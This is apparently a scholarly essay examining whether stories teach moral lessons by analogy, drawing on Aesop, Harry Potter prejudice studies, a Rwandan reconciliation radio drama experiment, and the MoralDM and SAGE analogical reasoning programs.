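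In both experiments, asking children to retell the story may have interfered with the result. Russell and Cain suggest that children who expect a memory test concentrate on the events and pay less attention to the story's point. But without the retelling, the researchers would not have known what the children remembered.

Norenzayan and colleagues tested memory after a week but did not ask anyone to use what they remembered. The experiments on sharing and honesty tested use within minutes, before many children could have forgotten the story. The larger gap is that none of these experiments varied the number of impossible things in a story and then measured, in the same listeners weeks later, both how much they remembered and whether they applied the lesson without a reminder. A gain on one measure could be outweighed by a loss on the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent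 of listeners remember a realistic story and 20 per cent of those apply it, which is 6 per cent of all listeners. If a talking animal raised memory to 40 per cent but halved the rate of application, only 4 per cent would apply the lesson. With other figures, the talking animal would lead more listeners to apply it, and the existing experiments do not show which figures are closer to the truth.

### The lion and the mouse

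Aesop's fable of the lion and the mouse shows how the same feature of a story could affect memory and application differently. A mouse wakes a lion, who catches her and is about to eat her. She begs for her life and promises to repay him. He laughs but lets her go. Later he is caught in a hunter's net, and the mouse gnaws through the ropes.

The fable would have one counterintuitive element by the method used for the Grimm tales if a rater counted the talking animals together, or two if the rater counted the lion and the mouse separately. Everything else in it could happen, since mice gnaw ropes and hunters use nets. This puts the fable at or just below the bottom of the range that Norenzayan and colleagues favour, and within the range of one to two. If their phrase lists are a good guide, the talking should also help a listener remember the ordinary parts, such as the promise and the laugh.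 The contrast in size between the lion and the mouse probably helps too, although it isn't counterintuitive.

Suppose a ten-year-old boy finds that the five-year-old next door has broken his kite. He could get her into serious trouble. She says she will make it up to him, which he finds funny because he cannot think of anything she could do for him. The boy corresponds to the lion, the girl to the mouse, and the broken kite to the lion's interrupted sleep. If he maps the fable onto his situation, the candidate inferences are that he should let her off and that she may one day help him in a way he cannot foresee.

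Little in the garden would remind the boy of the fable, since there are no paws, teeth or nets there. His power comes from his age and the likelihood that adults will believe him, rather than from his body, as the lion's does. MAC/FAC's first stage would probably screen the fable out, so a boy who could recite it word for word might still complain to the girl's parents.

Speech breaks expectations about animals, but it also makes them enough like people for the fable to have a moral. Without it, the mouse could not plead or promise, and the lion would just be an animal that lost interest in a small meal. On this view, the animals' bodies hide the story's similarity to human life and their speech partly reveals it, which would fit Larsen and colleagues' finding that children gave more when they saw the animals as human. If children quarantine fantasy from real life, however, speech has the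 opposite effect, because it shows them that none of this happened in their world.

A reminder from a parent would get the boy past most of these obstacles, but he might still draw the wrong lesson from the story. The lion's mercy pays off, so the boy could decide to be kind to the girl because she may be useful later, and not to bother being kind to someone who never will be.

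## Harry Potter and a Rwandan radio drama: invented groups and real prejudice

The fable of the lion and the mouse is about how a powerful individual treats a weaker one, but other stories are about how whole groups treat each other. A story in which people despise an invented group might change how its audience feels about a real one. Researchers have tested this with the Harry Potter novels in Italy and England, and with a Rwandan radio drama about two feuding fictional communities. Analogy is an obvious explanation for any success, because the audience could apply what they learn about the invented groups to real ones. But a story might also reduce prejudice in people who never notice the parallel.

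### The two parallels

Harry Potter is an orphan who learns at 11 that he is a wizard and goes to a school of magic. Many wizards care a lot about ancestry, and the villain, Voldemort, believes that only "pure-blood" wizards should hold power. Harry's friend Hermione is the most talented young witch in the school, but her parents have no magic. In the second novel, a classmate, Draco Malfoy, calls her a "filthy little Mudblood". She feels humiliated, and Harry and her other friends are furious.

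Vezzali, Stathi and colleagues (2015), in *The greatest magic of Harry Potter*, tested whether scenes like this one could improve Italian children's attitudes towards immigrants. A child who treated the scene as an analogy would have to match its parts to real life roughly as follows:

| In the novel | In an Italian school |
|---|---|
| Wizards from magical families | Children from Italian families |
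| Hermione, whose parents have no magic | A child whose family came from another country |
| The word "Mudblood" | An insult about where someone's family comes from |
| Malfoy | A classmate who looks down on immigrants |
| Harry, who takes Hermione's side | The child hearing the story |

The candidate inference is that the child should make friends with immigrant classmates and stand up for them. The match is looser for the other groups in the research, gay people and refugees. Ancestry has no clear counterpart in prejudice against gay people, so a reader would have to drop it and keep only the pattern of despising people for something they did not choose. Vezzali and colleagues see this looseness as an advantage, because the novels' elves, goblins and half-giants do not stand for any particular real group, so readers may connect them with many. But the research on retrieval suggests a drawback,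 since little about a goblin would remind a reader of a refugee.

The Rwandan drama, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), has a much closer parallel. In 1994, a genocide killed more than a tenth of Rwanda's population and three-quarters of its Tutsi minority within three months, and a radio station helped to incite it. Ten years later, an organisation called LaBenevolencija made a radio soap opera to promote reconciliation. Its writers invented two communities because censors would not have allowed them to mention Hutus and Tutsis. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, describes the plot, which corresponds to Rwanda's history as follows:

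| In the drama | In Rwanda |
|---|---|
| Two communities that live near each other | Hutus and Tutsis, who had long lived side by side and intermarried |
| A land shortage, and government favours for one community | Economic crisis, and a politics organised around ethnic groups |
| Leaders who call for violence | Extremist Hutu politicians |
| An attack on the more prosperous community | The genocide |
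| Deaths, trauma and refugees | Deaths, trauma and refugees |
| A boy and girl from opposite sides who fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace | Something listeners could do themselves |

The characters also use Rwandan proverbs, sing traditional songs and live like ordinary rural Rwandans. The drama therefore matched listeners' lives in structure and also had surface similarities to remind them of those lives. The Italian children, by contrast, had to connect a school of magic to their own school.

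### Six weeks of guided reading

In their only experiment, Vezzali and colleagues worked with 34 fifth graders at a school in northern Italy. Once a week for six weeks, a researcher met the children in groups of five or six, summarised the plot so far, read passages aloud and led a discussion. Half the children heard passages about prejudice, then talked about the prejudiced acts, the suffering they caused and what Harry did about them. The other half heard unrelated passages, such as Harry buying his first wand. After a scene about Quidditch, the wizards' main sport, they talked about the sports they liked.

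A week after the last session, the children rated from 1 to 5 how great it would be to have more pupils from other countries in their school and in their neighbourhood. The average had fallen from 2.39 to 2.20 among children who heard about prejudice, and from 1.94 to 1.76 among the others, so neither group had become more welcoming overall.

Vezzali and colleagues report a benefit only in children who especially wanted to be like Harry. Among children one standard deviation above the average on this measure, those who had heard about prejudice scored about a point higher than those who had not. Among children one standard deviation below the average, those who had heard about prejudice scored about half a point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because these are comparisons between groups, the children who admired Harry may have become more welcoming, or their attitudes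 may have stayed the same while those of the comparison group worsened.

A one-point difference is also surprisingly large. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled research on whether people adopt the views in stories, both factual and fictional. Exposure to a story had an average correlation of .19 with attitudes that fit it (over 7,000 people), and .17 with beliefs. A correlation of .19 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the average person who received the story would agree with its view more than about 65 per cent of those who did not. The effects varied widely, but the gap among Harry's admirers was about 1.1 standard deviations, nearly three times the average. With 17 children in each group, an experiment would detect an average effect only about one time in five, and small experiments that do reach significance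 tend to exaggerate the effect.

There are other reasons for doubt. The children met in only about six discussion groups, where they could influence one another, but Vezzali and colleagues analyzed their answers as if they were independent. They do not say that they assigned children to the two conditions at random. They also seem to have asked who wanted to be like Harry only after the sessions, so the discussions could have affected the answers.

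### The story or the discussion

Even if the effect is real, the novels may not have caused it. Half the children spent six sessions talking with an adult about unfair treatment, while the other half talked about things like sport. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* (Gasser, Dammert and Murphy, 2022) reviews three accounts of social learning from stories: children take in the moral message, they practise understanding other people's minds and feelings, or they learn by discussing the story. The Italian experiment combined all three.

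The discussion could also have helped the children draw the analogy. An adult who asks why Malfoy's insult was wrong is pointing to the relation that matters, much as "why" questions helped younger children find a story's lesson. The adult was also showing the children which opinions the researchers were likely to approve of, and the children then gave their own in the questionnaire.

Vezzali and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the reading and the discussion. They cite an experiment by Johnson and Aboud in which White children aged five to eight heard stories about friendship between ethnic groups. The children's attitudes towards Black people were no different when the researcher reinforced the message than when the researcher only read the story. Because both groups heard the story, the comparison cannot show that the reading changed anyone's attitude. A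 better design would add two groups to the Italian experiment, one that reads the passages without discussing them and one that discusses prejudice without reading the passages.

### Counting the books people had read

The other two studies had no guided discussion, but they were surveys, not experiments. Vezzali and colleagues asked students how many of the seven novels they had read, how much they wanted to be like Harry or Voldemort, and what they thought of a real group. They presented the questions about Harry Potter and those about social attitudes as two unrelated studies, which should have made students less likely to tailor their answers.

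| Participants | Attitude measured | Correlation between books read and attitude | Who showed the expected pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 Italian high-school students | Rating of gay people from 0 to 100 | .05 | Those who identified more with Harry |
| 71 English undergraduates | Willingness to have a refugee as a neighbour, close friend and so on | −.10 | Those who identified less with Voldemort, but only in how well they said they could take a refugee's point of view |

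Students who had read more of the novels were therefore not noticeably more tolerant overall. Among the Italian students who identified more with Harry, each extra book was associated with a rating about 2.4 points higher. Identification was low overall, averaging 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, so even a student one standard deviation above the average scored only about 2.3. Those who liked Harry enough to read on may have liked him because they already sympathised with outsiders.

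In England, identifying with Harry made no difference. Vezzali and colleagues suggest that undergraduates find a boy less relevant as a model and define themselves against the adult villain instead. They estimated the pattern for students one standard deviation below the average on identification with Voldemort. But the average was 1.34 on a scale that starts at 1, so that point would be about 0.5, lower than anyone could score. (They used transformed scores, which probably does not remove the problem.)

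Among students who identified less with Voldemort, those who had watched more Harry Potter films had *worse* attitudes towards refugees, and this association was statistically stronger than the one for the books. The films depict the same prejudices, so viewers should be able to draw an analogy too. Vezzali and colleagues discount the finding because it appeared in only one study, but the finding about Voldemort and the books also appeared in only one.

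### A year of listening in Rwanda

Paluck's experiment was larger and much better designed. She chose 12 Rwandan communities: eight from the general population, two of genocide survivors and two of the Twa, a very small ethnic minority. She matched them in pairs and randomly picked one of each pair to hear *Musekeweya*. The other heard *Urunana* ("Hand in Hand"), a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Forty adults from each community took part, 480 in all.

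Every month for a year, Rwandan research assistants visited each community with a portable stereo and played four 20-minute episodes to the group. Most Rwandans listen to the radio in groups, so Paluck kept the sessions as natural as she could, with local drinks and no guided discussion. People talked about the two programmes about equally and seemed just as interested in one as the other. National radio was also broadcasting *Musekeweya*, so she asked the health groups not to listen until the year was over and promised them recordings. If some of them listened anyway, the experiment would have understated the drama's effect.

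At the end of the year, researchers read out statements, and participants showed how much they agreed by pointing to one of four circles. Paluck classed some statements as personal beliefs about the drama's messages and others as perceptions of social norms, meaning what people do or ought to do.

| Statement (shortened) | Class | *Musekeweya* listeners compared with the health groups |
|---|---|---|
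| Mass violence grows out of a series of small acts | Belief | No difference |
| People who stand by while others do evil are also responsible | Belief | No difference |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | No reliable difference |
| People can recover from trauma | Belief | Agreed slightly less |
| I advise my children to marry only within our group | Norm | Agreed less |
| It is naive to trust | Norm | Agreed less |
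| If we disagree with someone, we should keep quiet | Norm | Agreed less |
| I should never talk about my most painful experiences | Norm | Agreed less |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | No difference |

The effects were moderate. Paluck estimated that a person with a 50 per cent chance of advising marriage within the group would have about a 40 per cent chance after a year of the drama. Listeners also reported slightly more empathy for prisoners, genocide survivors, poor people and political leaders.

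People's behaviour changed too. At a farewell party, a research assistant gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes and suggested that the group decide how to share them and pay for batteries. Two researchers at the back wrote down what people said. In the health groups, someone usually proposed giving everything to the local authority, the others agreed, and the discussion ended. In the *Musekeweya* groups, someone was more likely to object, for example by suggesting that the group manage the stereo together.

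The six health groups produced one dissenting opinion and one comment about the group's ability to cooperate. The six *Musekeweya* groups produced seven of each. These numbers are small, but the *Musekeweya* group had the higher combined count in all six pairs. By chance alone, the same program's group would have the higher count in every pair about one time in 32.

### Why conduct changed more than belief

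Some of the beliefs had little room to change. Both sets of listeners already agreed strongly that violence grows out of small acts, with an average of 3.6 out of 4. Other messages clashed with what people had lived through. Ninety-nine per cent of participants had been in Rwanda when the genocide began, and 69 per cent said it had killed at least one relative. One participant said the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain", and many who denied that bystanders share responsibility said they had been unarmed or helpless themselves. Paluck cites research suggesting that people judge a story more critically when it overlaps with their own lives.

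A close parallel therefore has a drawback in an analogy. Rwandans could easily see which real events the drama resembled, but they also knew those events better than any scriptwriter could, so they were well placed to evaluate the candidate inferences and reject some of them. An Italian child who has never thought much about immigration has less knowledge or opinion to weigh against Harry's example.

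Paluck thinks a broadcast can change norms more easily than beliefs because each listener also learns how the neighbours respond. Rwandan proverbs advise people in a weak position to stay calm and avoid getting involved. Someone who privately resented this advice could hear a character defy a leader, notice the neighbours cheering, and conclude that speaking up had become more acceptable. They would not need new beliefs about the causes of violence. Similarly, some listeners apparently still thought that marriages between groups cause tension, but no longer thought they should forbid such marriages.

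Listeners' discussions with their neighbours fit this account. In private, both sets of listeners reported about the same level of mistrust in their communities. When researchers asked about this in discussion groups, 39 per cent of comments in the health groups flatly denied any mistrust, compared with 7 per cent in the *Musekeweya* groups. The drama seems to have made people more willing to admit in public what they already thought.

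However, Paluck's conclusion depends on a clearer line between beliefs and norms than there is. "It is naive to trust" and "we should keep quiet" are about what people ought to do, but they are also the speaker's own opinions. The only statement plainly about what other people are like was that there is mistrust in the community, and responses to it did not change. A more cautious conclusion is that the drama changed listeners' views about how to act more than their views about how violence and trauma work. That leaves more room for analogy to have played a part, since moral stories usually teach people how to act.

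### Absorption in the story

Listeners might also take on a story's outlook because they are caught up in it. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called this absorption *transportation* in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). A transported reader pictures the events, feels strongly about them and pays attention to little else, which may leave less capacity for objections. In their experiments, readers who were more absorbed agreed more with the beliefs a story implied, and labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

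The Rwandan listeners were absorbed enough to cry out when a character was beaten and to call to the heroine to hold on when her romance ran into trouble. But the health groups were about as absorbed in their own drama, so absorption alone cannot explain why the two sets of listeners differed. Absorption may have strengthened the effect of whatever each drama contained. But if it worked by weakening objections, it should have changed beliefs about violence as well.

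Evidence that absorbed readers change more is also hard to interpret when researchers measure absorption without manipulating it. *Enhancing Awareness of Moral Residue Through Literature* (2026) examined whether literature makes readers more aware that they could feel anguished responsibility for something others would be wrong to blame them for. This awareness did not differ between the experimental conditions, yet its strongest predictor was transportation, or absorption in the story. People who are easily absorbed may simply be more inclined to recognise such feelings.

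Researchers could separate the effect of absorption from that of analogy by comparing two equally exciting versions of the story, one in which Malfoy humiliates Hermione over her parents and the other over her poor flying. If both versions improved attitudes towards immigrants equally, absorption or sympathy for a victim would be enough to explain the change. If only the version about her parents improved attitudes, the match with real prejudice would matter.

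A story about a real group does not need such a match. *Preaching to the Choir and Beyond* (2022) found across three studies that a memoir by an undocumented immigrant in the United States softened attitudes towards undocumented immigrants more than an expository text did. Readers' feelings for one immigrant could spread directly to others. Hermione is not an immigrant, so sympathy for her can extend to immigrants only if the reader notices a likeness or comes away with a broader sympathy for outsiders.

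### Identifying with a character

Identifying with Harry might produce that broader sympathy. Vezzali and colleagues draw on Bandura's social cognitive theory, a later version of the social learning theory that might explain the honesty experiments. On this theory, a child who wants to be like Harry copies his attitudes. They combine it with the *extended contact* hypothesis, which holds that people become less prejudiced when they know that a member of their own group has a friend in another. Harry takes the place of that group member, although he is a wizard and the readers are not.

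Identification and analogy can also work together. A reader can see that Malfoy treats Hermione the way a classmate treats an immigrant, but the similarity alone doesn't determine whose side to take. Someone who admired Voldemort could match every part of the two situations correctly and conclude that the pure-bloods were right. A reader who identified with Harry would take his place in the analogy and share his view of the conflict.

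If identification is enough without analogy, Harry's admirers should become friendlier towards people in general, including groups that nobody looks down on. If they are using an analogy, their attitudes should improve mainly towards groups treated like Hermione, and mainly among readers who can say which real people are in her position. Vezzali and colleagues did not ask whether readers saw a parallel or how they felt about the novels' invented groups, and they acknowledge that they lack direct evidence of how feelings about invented groups would carry over to real ones.

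### Learning what others approve of

If *Musekeweya* worked by showing people what their neighbours approve of, as the norms explanation holds, it should have less effect on someone who listens alone and believes that the neighbours are following another programme. Someone listening alone should be just as able to draw the analogy as someone in a group. Paluck could not test this because all her participants listened in groups, and she describes the effect of the drama as inseparable from the effect of hearing it together.

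Norms seem to explain the decision about the stereo better than the parallel with the genocide does. The decision did not concern ethnicity or violence, and the results were the same in single-ethnicity and mixed communities. Listeners could have compared deferring to the local authority with obeying the drama's warlike leaders, but learning that people may disagree in public would have been enough for them to dissent. Researchers could test this with a drama in which villagers challenge an official over some ordinary matter, with no feuding communities. If its listeners argued about the stereo as much as the original drama's listeners did, the parallel would not explain their dissent.

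Paluck reports that listeners nicknamed people in their own communities after the characters, calling pretty girls by the heroine's name and accused killers by the villain's. This is the clearest sign of analogy in either project. Good looks are only a surface likeness, but an accused killer's nickname is based on what he is said to have done. Listeners made these connections without a researcher's prompting, although nobody recorded whether those who used the nicknames were also the ones who changed.

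## MoralDM: a program that reasons from a library of cultural stories

The Rwandan nicknames are unusual because they show listeners making a connection. In most experiments, researchers have to infer an analogy from people's choices and comments. A program that reasons by analogy can record each step, so anyone can check which story it used, how it matched the parts and why it accepted or rejected the conclusion. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes one such program, MoralDM. A year later, Dehghani ran an extended version on the stories of the wrestler, the boy soldier and the farmer, and reported that its answers matched those of his Iranian participants.

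MoralDM dates from before large language models, when researchers often wrote out a program's knowledge as logical statements. Its technology is outdated, but MoralDM is still worth following step by step because writing a program requires settling questions that a theory in words can leave open, such as how alike two stories must be and which differences stop a lesson from one applying to the other.

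### From English to logic

Both accounts of MoralDM illustrate it with a dilemma by the psychologists Ritov and Baron. During a famine, a convoy of trucks is carrying food to a refugee camp. Sending the convoy to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Ritov and Baron's participants tended not to redirect the convoy.

Because MoralDM could not read ordinary English, a researcher first rewrote each dilemma in short sentences, such as "The order will cause 100 people to die in the first refugee camp." A language program called EA NLU then produced possible meanings, and the researcher chose among them, even for the word "in."

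The result was a list of statements in predicate calculus, a notation for naming things and stating the relations between them. In simplified form, the list for the convoy included CHOICES(order, inaction), CAUSES(inaction, 1,000 deaths) and CAUSES(order, 100 deaths). The vocabulary came from ResearchCyc, a collection of everyday knowledge in logical form. MoralDM used more than a million of its facts.

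Dehghani and colleagues chose this method partly to guard against a common weakness of such models. Researchers who encode every example by hand may describe each one in whatever way produces the right answer. A shared vocabulary and a language program reduce this danger, but people still rewrote the text and picked the meanings. In one test, the language program could not handle eight of the 12 dilemmas, so the researchers encoded those by hand.

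### Sacred values and large numbers

People who hold a value sacred often pay less attention to how much good or harm a choice would do. MoralDM imitates this by comparing outcomes roughly. A setting called *k*, between 0 and 1, determines how rough the comparison is. The program treats two outcomes, A and B, as close if

|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)

and as distant if the gap is larger. Suppose one option saves 900 people and another saves 100, a gap of 800. With k at 0.5, the largest gap that counts as close is 450, so the outcomes are distant. With k at 0.9 it is 810, so they are close. A sacred value raises k, which makes the program less sensitive to numbers.

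The program then applies a set of rules:

- If no sacred value is at stake, it picks the option with the better total outcome.
- If a sacred value is at stake but the outcomes are distant, it still picks the better total.
- If a sacred value is at stake and the outcomes are close, it prefers doing nothing to an action that would violate the value.

In the convoy case, the order scores 900 (1,000 lives saved minus 100 lost) and inaction scores −900. According to Dehghani and colleagues, the program raises k from 0 to 1 because human life is sacred. It then treats the two outcomes as close and leaves the convoy alone.

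The formulas as printed do not give this result. The gap between 900 and −900 is 1,800, but even with k at 1, outcomes count as close only if the gap is 900 or less. If the program ignored the minus sign, the gap would be zero and the outcomes would be close whether or not a life was sacred. The code presumably did something slightly different. The general idea is clear, but the worked example does not show that the sacred value made the difference.

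### Three checks on an analogy

Alongside the rules, MoralDM compares the dilemma with every solved case in its library. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine from MAC/FAC's second stage, which scores each match and produces candidate inferences, including one about what to do. In the 2009 version, an analogy has to pass three checks before the program will use it:

- **Similarity:** the score, adjusted for the length of the case, must be above 0.45.
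- **Outcomes:** the two options must have the same relation in both cases, for example close in both.
- **Intention:** if the character in the stored case acts from a morally good intention, the intention carried over to the new case must have the same moral value.

The 2008 version had only the checks on similarity and outcomes. Dehghani set the similarity threshold by trying six values on four dilemmas he picked at random from the program's test set, so the program's success on those four is weaker evidence than its success on the rest.

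If several stored cases pass, MoralDM takes the choice that most of them support and breaks ties by average similarity. If only the analogy or only the rules give an answer, it uses that answer. When the two disagree, the 2008 version follows the rules, but the 2009 version follows the analogy if the stored case is a close match. This change matters a great deal for the Iranian stories.

### How well it did on laboratory dilemmas

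Dehghani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the choice participants made in the original psychology experiments. MoralDM answered all eight dilemmas in one set correctly, and 11 of the 12 from Ritov and Baron, which had needed so much hand encoding. Analogy supplied three answers that the rules could not. In a dilemma about Israeli settlements, for example, the program had no rule stating that Israelis might hold land sacred, but it found an answer through a case about a nature reserve.

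This illustrates why a library might help, since nobody can write a rule for everything. The score of 11 out of 12 is less impressive. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, later extended the program and left many of its dilemmas out of their test because the right answer was always to do nothing. If those dilemmas include Ritov and Baron's 12, as they seem to, a program that always did nothing would have got all 12 right.

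Another test used the set of eight dilemmas to see what happens as a library grows. Dehghani and colleagues built all 254 possible libraries containing between one and seven of the eight solved cases, and tested the analogy part of the program on the cases left out. Larger libraries mostly let it answer cases it could not answer before, and it gave more correct answers. The share of wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 per cent, but this change could be due to chance.

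### Three ways to represent a culture

Dehghani wanted one program that could imitate the judgements of different cultures, and he describes three things a researcher could change.

The simplest part to change when modelling another culture is the list of sacred values. Menominee Native Americans hold nature sacred in a way that European Americans in the same region do not, so a researcher modelling the Menominee could add the protection of nature to the list. The program would then be less likely to trade a forest for something else.

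A researcher can also change the story library. The program can use Pourya Vali's story as a precedent only if the library contains it. Of the possible changes, changing the library bears most directly on the explanation by analogy.

Finally, a culture may have its own rules for making decisions. Dehghani gave four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 students in Iran. The results differed from the earlier ones in that 79 per cent of the students who considered human life sacred said the convoy should go to the second camp. Many explained that it is right to sacrifice a smaller group to save a larger one. He took this as a distinct way of reasoning, in which a person gives up one sacred thing to save others, and added a rule for it to the program. With the new rule, the program's choices matched those of the Iranian majority on all four dilemmas.

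This rule calls for caution because Dehghani wrote it after seeing the answers to the same four dilemmas, so agreement was almost guaranteed. The students' explanation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, which favours 1,000 lives over 100. The heroes of the Iranian stories give up something of their own, whereas sending the convoy elsewhere sacrifices 100 strangers, so the farmer's example doesn't support doing it.

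### The farmer's story inside the program

For the main simulation, Dehghani put the three national stories in the library and ran the altered versions through the program one at a time.

In the surface version, a man with a flashlight sees a bus heading for a collapsed bridge. The engine matches the man to the farmer, the bus to the train and the flashlight to the oil lamp. The farmer chose to risk his life, so the candidate inference is that the man should too. The program also carries over the farmer's intention to save the people on board. That intention has the same moral value in both stories, so the program accepts the analogy.

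The structural version keeps the setting of the farmer's story, but the station manager can reroute the train, and standing on the tracks will bring the man fame and perhaps money. The two cases are still very similar, so the score is well above the threshold. But the program infers that the man intends, among other things, to become famous and be paid, and it does not give this intention the same moral value as the farmer's. It therefore rejects the analogy and uses the answer from its rules.

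| | Surface changed | Structure changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar enough to the farmer's story | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intention has the same moral value | Yes | No | No |
| Answer from analogy | Risk his life | None | None |
| Answer from the rules | Run to the station | Run to the station | Run to the station |
| MoralDM's answer | Risk his life | Run to the station | Run to the station |

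In the surface version, analogy and the rules give different answers, so the result depends on which takes precedence. Under the 2008 arrangement, the rules would have taken precedence, and the man would have run to the station in every version. The structural version depends on the intention check, which the 2008 program also lacked. Both additions may be sensible, but the simulation could not have worked without them.

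MoralDM's intention check also relies on the questionable assumption that a person who chooses an option intends the consequences the text lists for it. A man can stand on the tracks to save the passengers, knowing that he will become famous but not caring about it. Someone who reads the dilemma this way has little reason to think less of him, which may partly explain why 56 per cent of Iranians still wanted him to take the risk.

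Dehghani explains the wrestler's structural version in the same way, since losing a match to buy someone expensive clothes is less admirable than losing it to buy a house. His explanation fits the boy soldier less well. In that version, the commander will order a strike if the boy warns him, so the boy has a better alternative, but his intention in jumping under the tank could be just as noble as Hossein's.

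### What people had to do for the program

A child who hears a story has to work out what is admirable about it, and the third graders who heard about Kim's change found this difficult. MoralDM mostly skips this step. Its encoded version of Pourya Vali's story includes an explicit statement that his intention has high moral value. EA NLU helped produce such statements semi-automatically, with a researcher guiding it.

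The simplified English also made the story's logic plainer. In the original, Pourya Vali can lose the match and make the mother happy. The simplified version adds the facts needed for the intention check, that losing would risk his status and help the young athlete buy a house.

So the simulation shows, at most, what a reasoner could do with a culture's stories after someone else had understood them, not that a computer could learn the culture's morals by reading them.

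### Did it match the Iranians?

Dehghani concludes that MoralDM told the versions apart and matched the results of his Iranian participants. His description of how it treated each kind of change implies that it recommended sacrifice in the three surface versions and declined it in the other eight. In his tests on laboratory dilemmas, he had counted an answer as correct when it agreed with the majority. By that standard, the program did only moderately well:

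| Story | Agreed with most Iranians | Disagreed with most Iranians | Iranians evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler | Surface changed | Structure changed; both changed; sacred value changed | None |
| Boy soldier | Structure changed; both changed; sacred value changed | None | Surface changed |
| Farmer | Surface changed; both changed | Structure changed | None |

MoralDM agreed with the majority in six of the 11 versions. A program that had no stories and always recommended sacrifice would also have agreed in six.

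Most of MoralDM's disagreements with the Iranian participants involve the wrestler. When the rival's mother wanted expensive clothes, 65 per cent of Iranians still thought the champion should lose, but MoralDM chose winning. Its analogy had failed, so it could consider only the benefit to the main character. Most of the Iranians seem to have had another reason for generosity, perhaps a different story, a general admiration for sacrifice or sympathy for the old woman.

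MoralDM did better at matching the difference between versions. In all three stories, fewer Iranians chose sacrifice after a structural change than after a surface change, and the program's answer changed in the same direction. This comparison is arguably more important, because the theory predicts that a structural change will weaken the story's influence, not that it will turn most people against sacrifice. But the program went from a definite yes to a definite no, while the share of Iranians choosing sacrifice fell by 18 points in two of the stories and 27 in the third. The program also predicted a drop for the version of the wrestler's story with both changes, where there was almost none.

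The program gave one answer per version, so it could not reproduce percentages. It also had only one relevant story in its library each time, so it could not model competition between stories. As a modest extension, Dehghani could have added the competing tales that he used to explain the wrestler results, then run the program many times with different selections of stories to represent people who know different ones. If sacrifice had then become common in the version with both changes but not in the structural one, his explanation would have gained some support.

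MoralDM does not model how a dilemma reminds people of a story, either. It compares a dilemma with everything it has stored, so its comparisons always include the right story. By contrast, many of the Iranians who read the wrestler dilemmas did not name Pourya Vali.

### Taking the stories away

To imitate the Americans, Dehghani removed the three stories. Without a precedent, the program fell back on its rules and always chose whatever most benefited the main character. Its choices matched the American majority's in all 11 versions, but only because most Americans declined the sacrifice each time.

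MoralDM's agreement with the Americans obscures a large difference between stories. Almost no American wanted the player to lose the match, but between 37 and 48 per cent wanted the man to risk his life for a train or bus. MoralDM treats the two dilemmas alike, as if people without these stories cared only about themselves. But Americans have other stories and other reasons to save a busload of people.

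This is odder given how the program handled the convoy, where it added up the lives of everyone affected and treated human life as sacred. In the farmer's dilemma, it considered only what was best for the farmer, although a whole train was in danger. Dehghani says he had not given it specific rules for these stories. If it had counted the passengers as it counted the refugees, it might have recommended the risk without any story, and removing the stories would no longer have made it selfish. The contrast between the "Iranian" and "American" programs therefore depends on both the library and what the rules count as a benefit.

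### Why comparing every case scales badly

MoralDM searched its library by comparing the full structure of a dilemma with that of every stored case. Each comparison is slow, though the search was manageable with three stories or a dozen dilemmas. A person knows thousands of stories and may react to a dilemma almost at once. Blass and Forbus therefore replaced the exhaustive search with MAC/FAC, whose quick first stage, in their version, selects at most three cases for the full comparison.

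That solves the speed problem but brings back the problem of surface similarity. Two of their dilemmas show how serious it can be. In one, a bomb in a restaurant will kill nine guests unless someone throws it onto the patio, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the nine is to throw a guest onto the bomb. Most people accept the first action and reject the second. Yet each dilemma resembles the other more than anything else, so a program that has one stored will probably retrieve it for the other and copy the wrong answer.

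### Building a general pattern from cases

Blass and Forbus tried to solve this with a program called SAGE, which combines similar cases into a *generalisation*. When a new case arrives, SAGE uses MAC/FAC to find the most similar item it has stored. If the similarity is above a threshold, it merges the two. Otherwise it stores the new case separately and may merge a later case with it.

Suppose SAGE has the farmer's story and receives a case in which a woman with a torch stands in front of a bus. The merged version replaces the farmer and the woman with an unnamed person, and the train and the bus with an unnamed vehicle. It keeps every fact from both cases but gives each a probability. The person stands in the vehicle's path in both cases, so that fact has a probability of 1. The oil lamp appears in only one, so its probability is 1/2. If a third case is added in which a man rows out with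 a flare to stop a ferry, the lamp's probability drops to 1/3. Facts whose probability falls below a set cutoff no longer count in comparisons, so details that differ from case to case gradually lose their influence.

The result is close to a schema. It suggests more exactly how Iranians who did not name Pourya Vali might still have been applying something they had learned from stories. They could have matched the dilemma to a pattern common to many stories without recalling any one of them.

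People often need a prompt to compare two stories. SAGE has the advantage of making a comparison whenever a case arrives, but it relies on MAC/FAC to find the right case to compare. It might never merge the stories of Karla the hawk and the small country with advanced computers, because MAC/FAC may not retrieve either one when given the other. The method should therefore work best for stories that already look somewhat alike.

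### Eight confusing dilemmas

Blass and Forbus tested the method on eight dilemmas similar to the trolley problem, arranged in four pairs like the two about the bomb. In one dilemma of each pair, harm to a few people is a side effect of saving more, while in the other it is the means of saving them. The principle of double effect, which many people seem to follow without being able to state it, permits some harms of the first kind but forbids the second. They ran the program on each dilemma using every possible selection of the other seven, in turn, as its library. Three of the seven pointed to the right answer and four to the wrong one.

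| What the program searched | Correct with all seven cases stored |
|---|---|
| Every case, with a full comparison each time | 100% |
| Generalisations only, through MAC/FAC | 100% |
| Generalisations and single cases, through MAC/FAC | 100% |
| Single cases only, through MAC/FAC | 75% |

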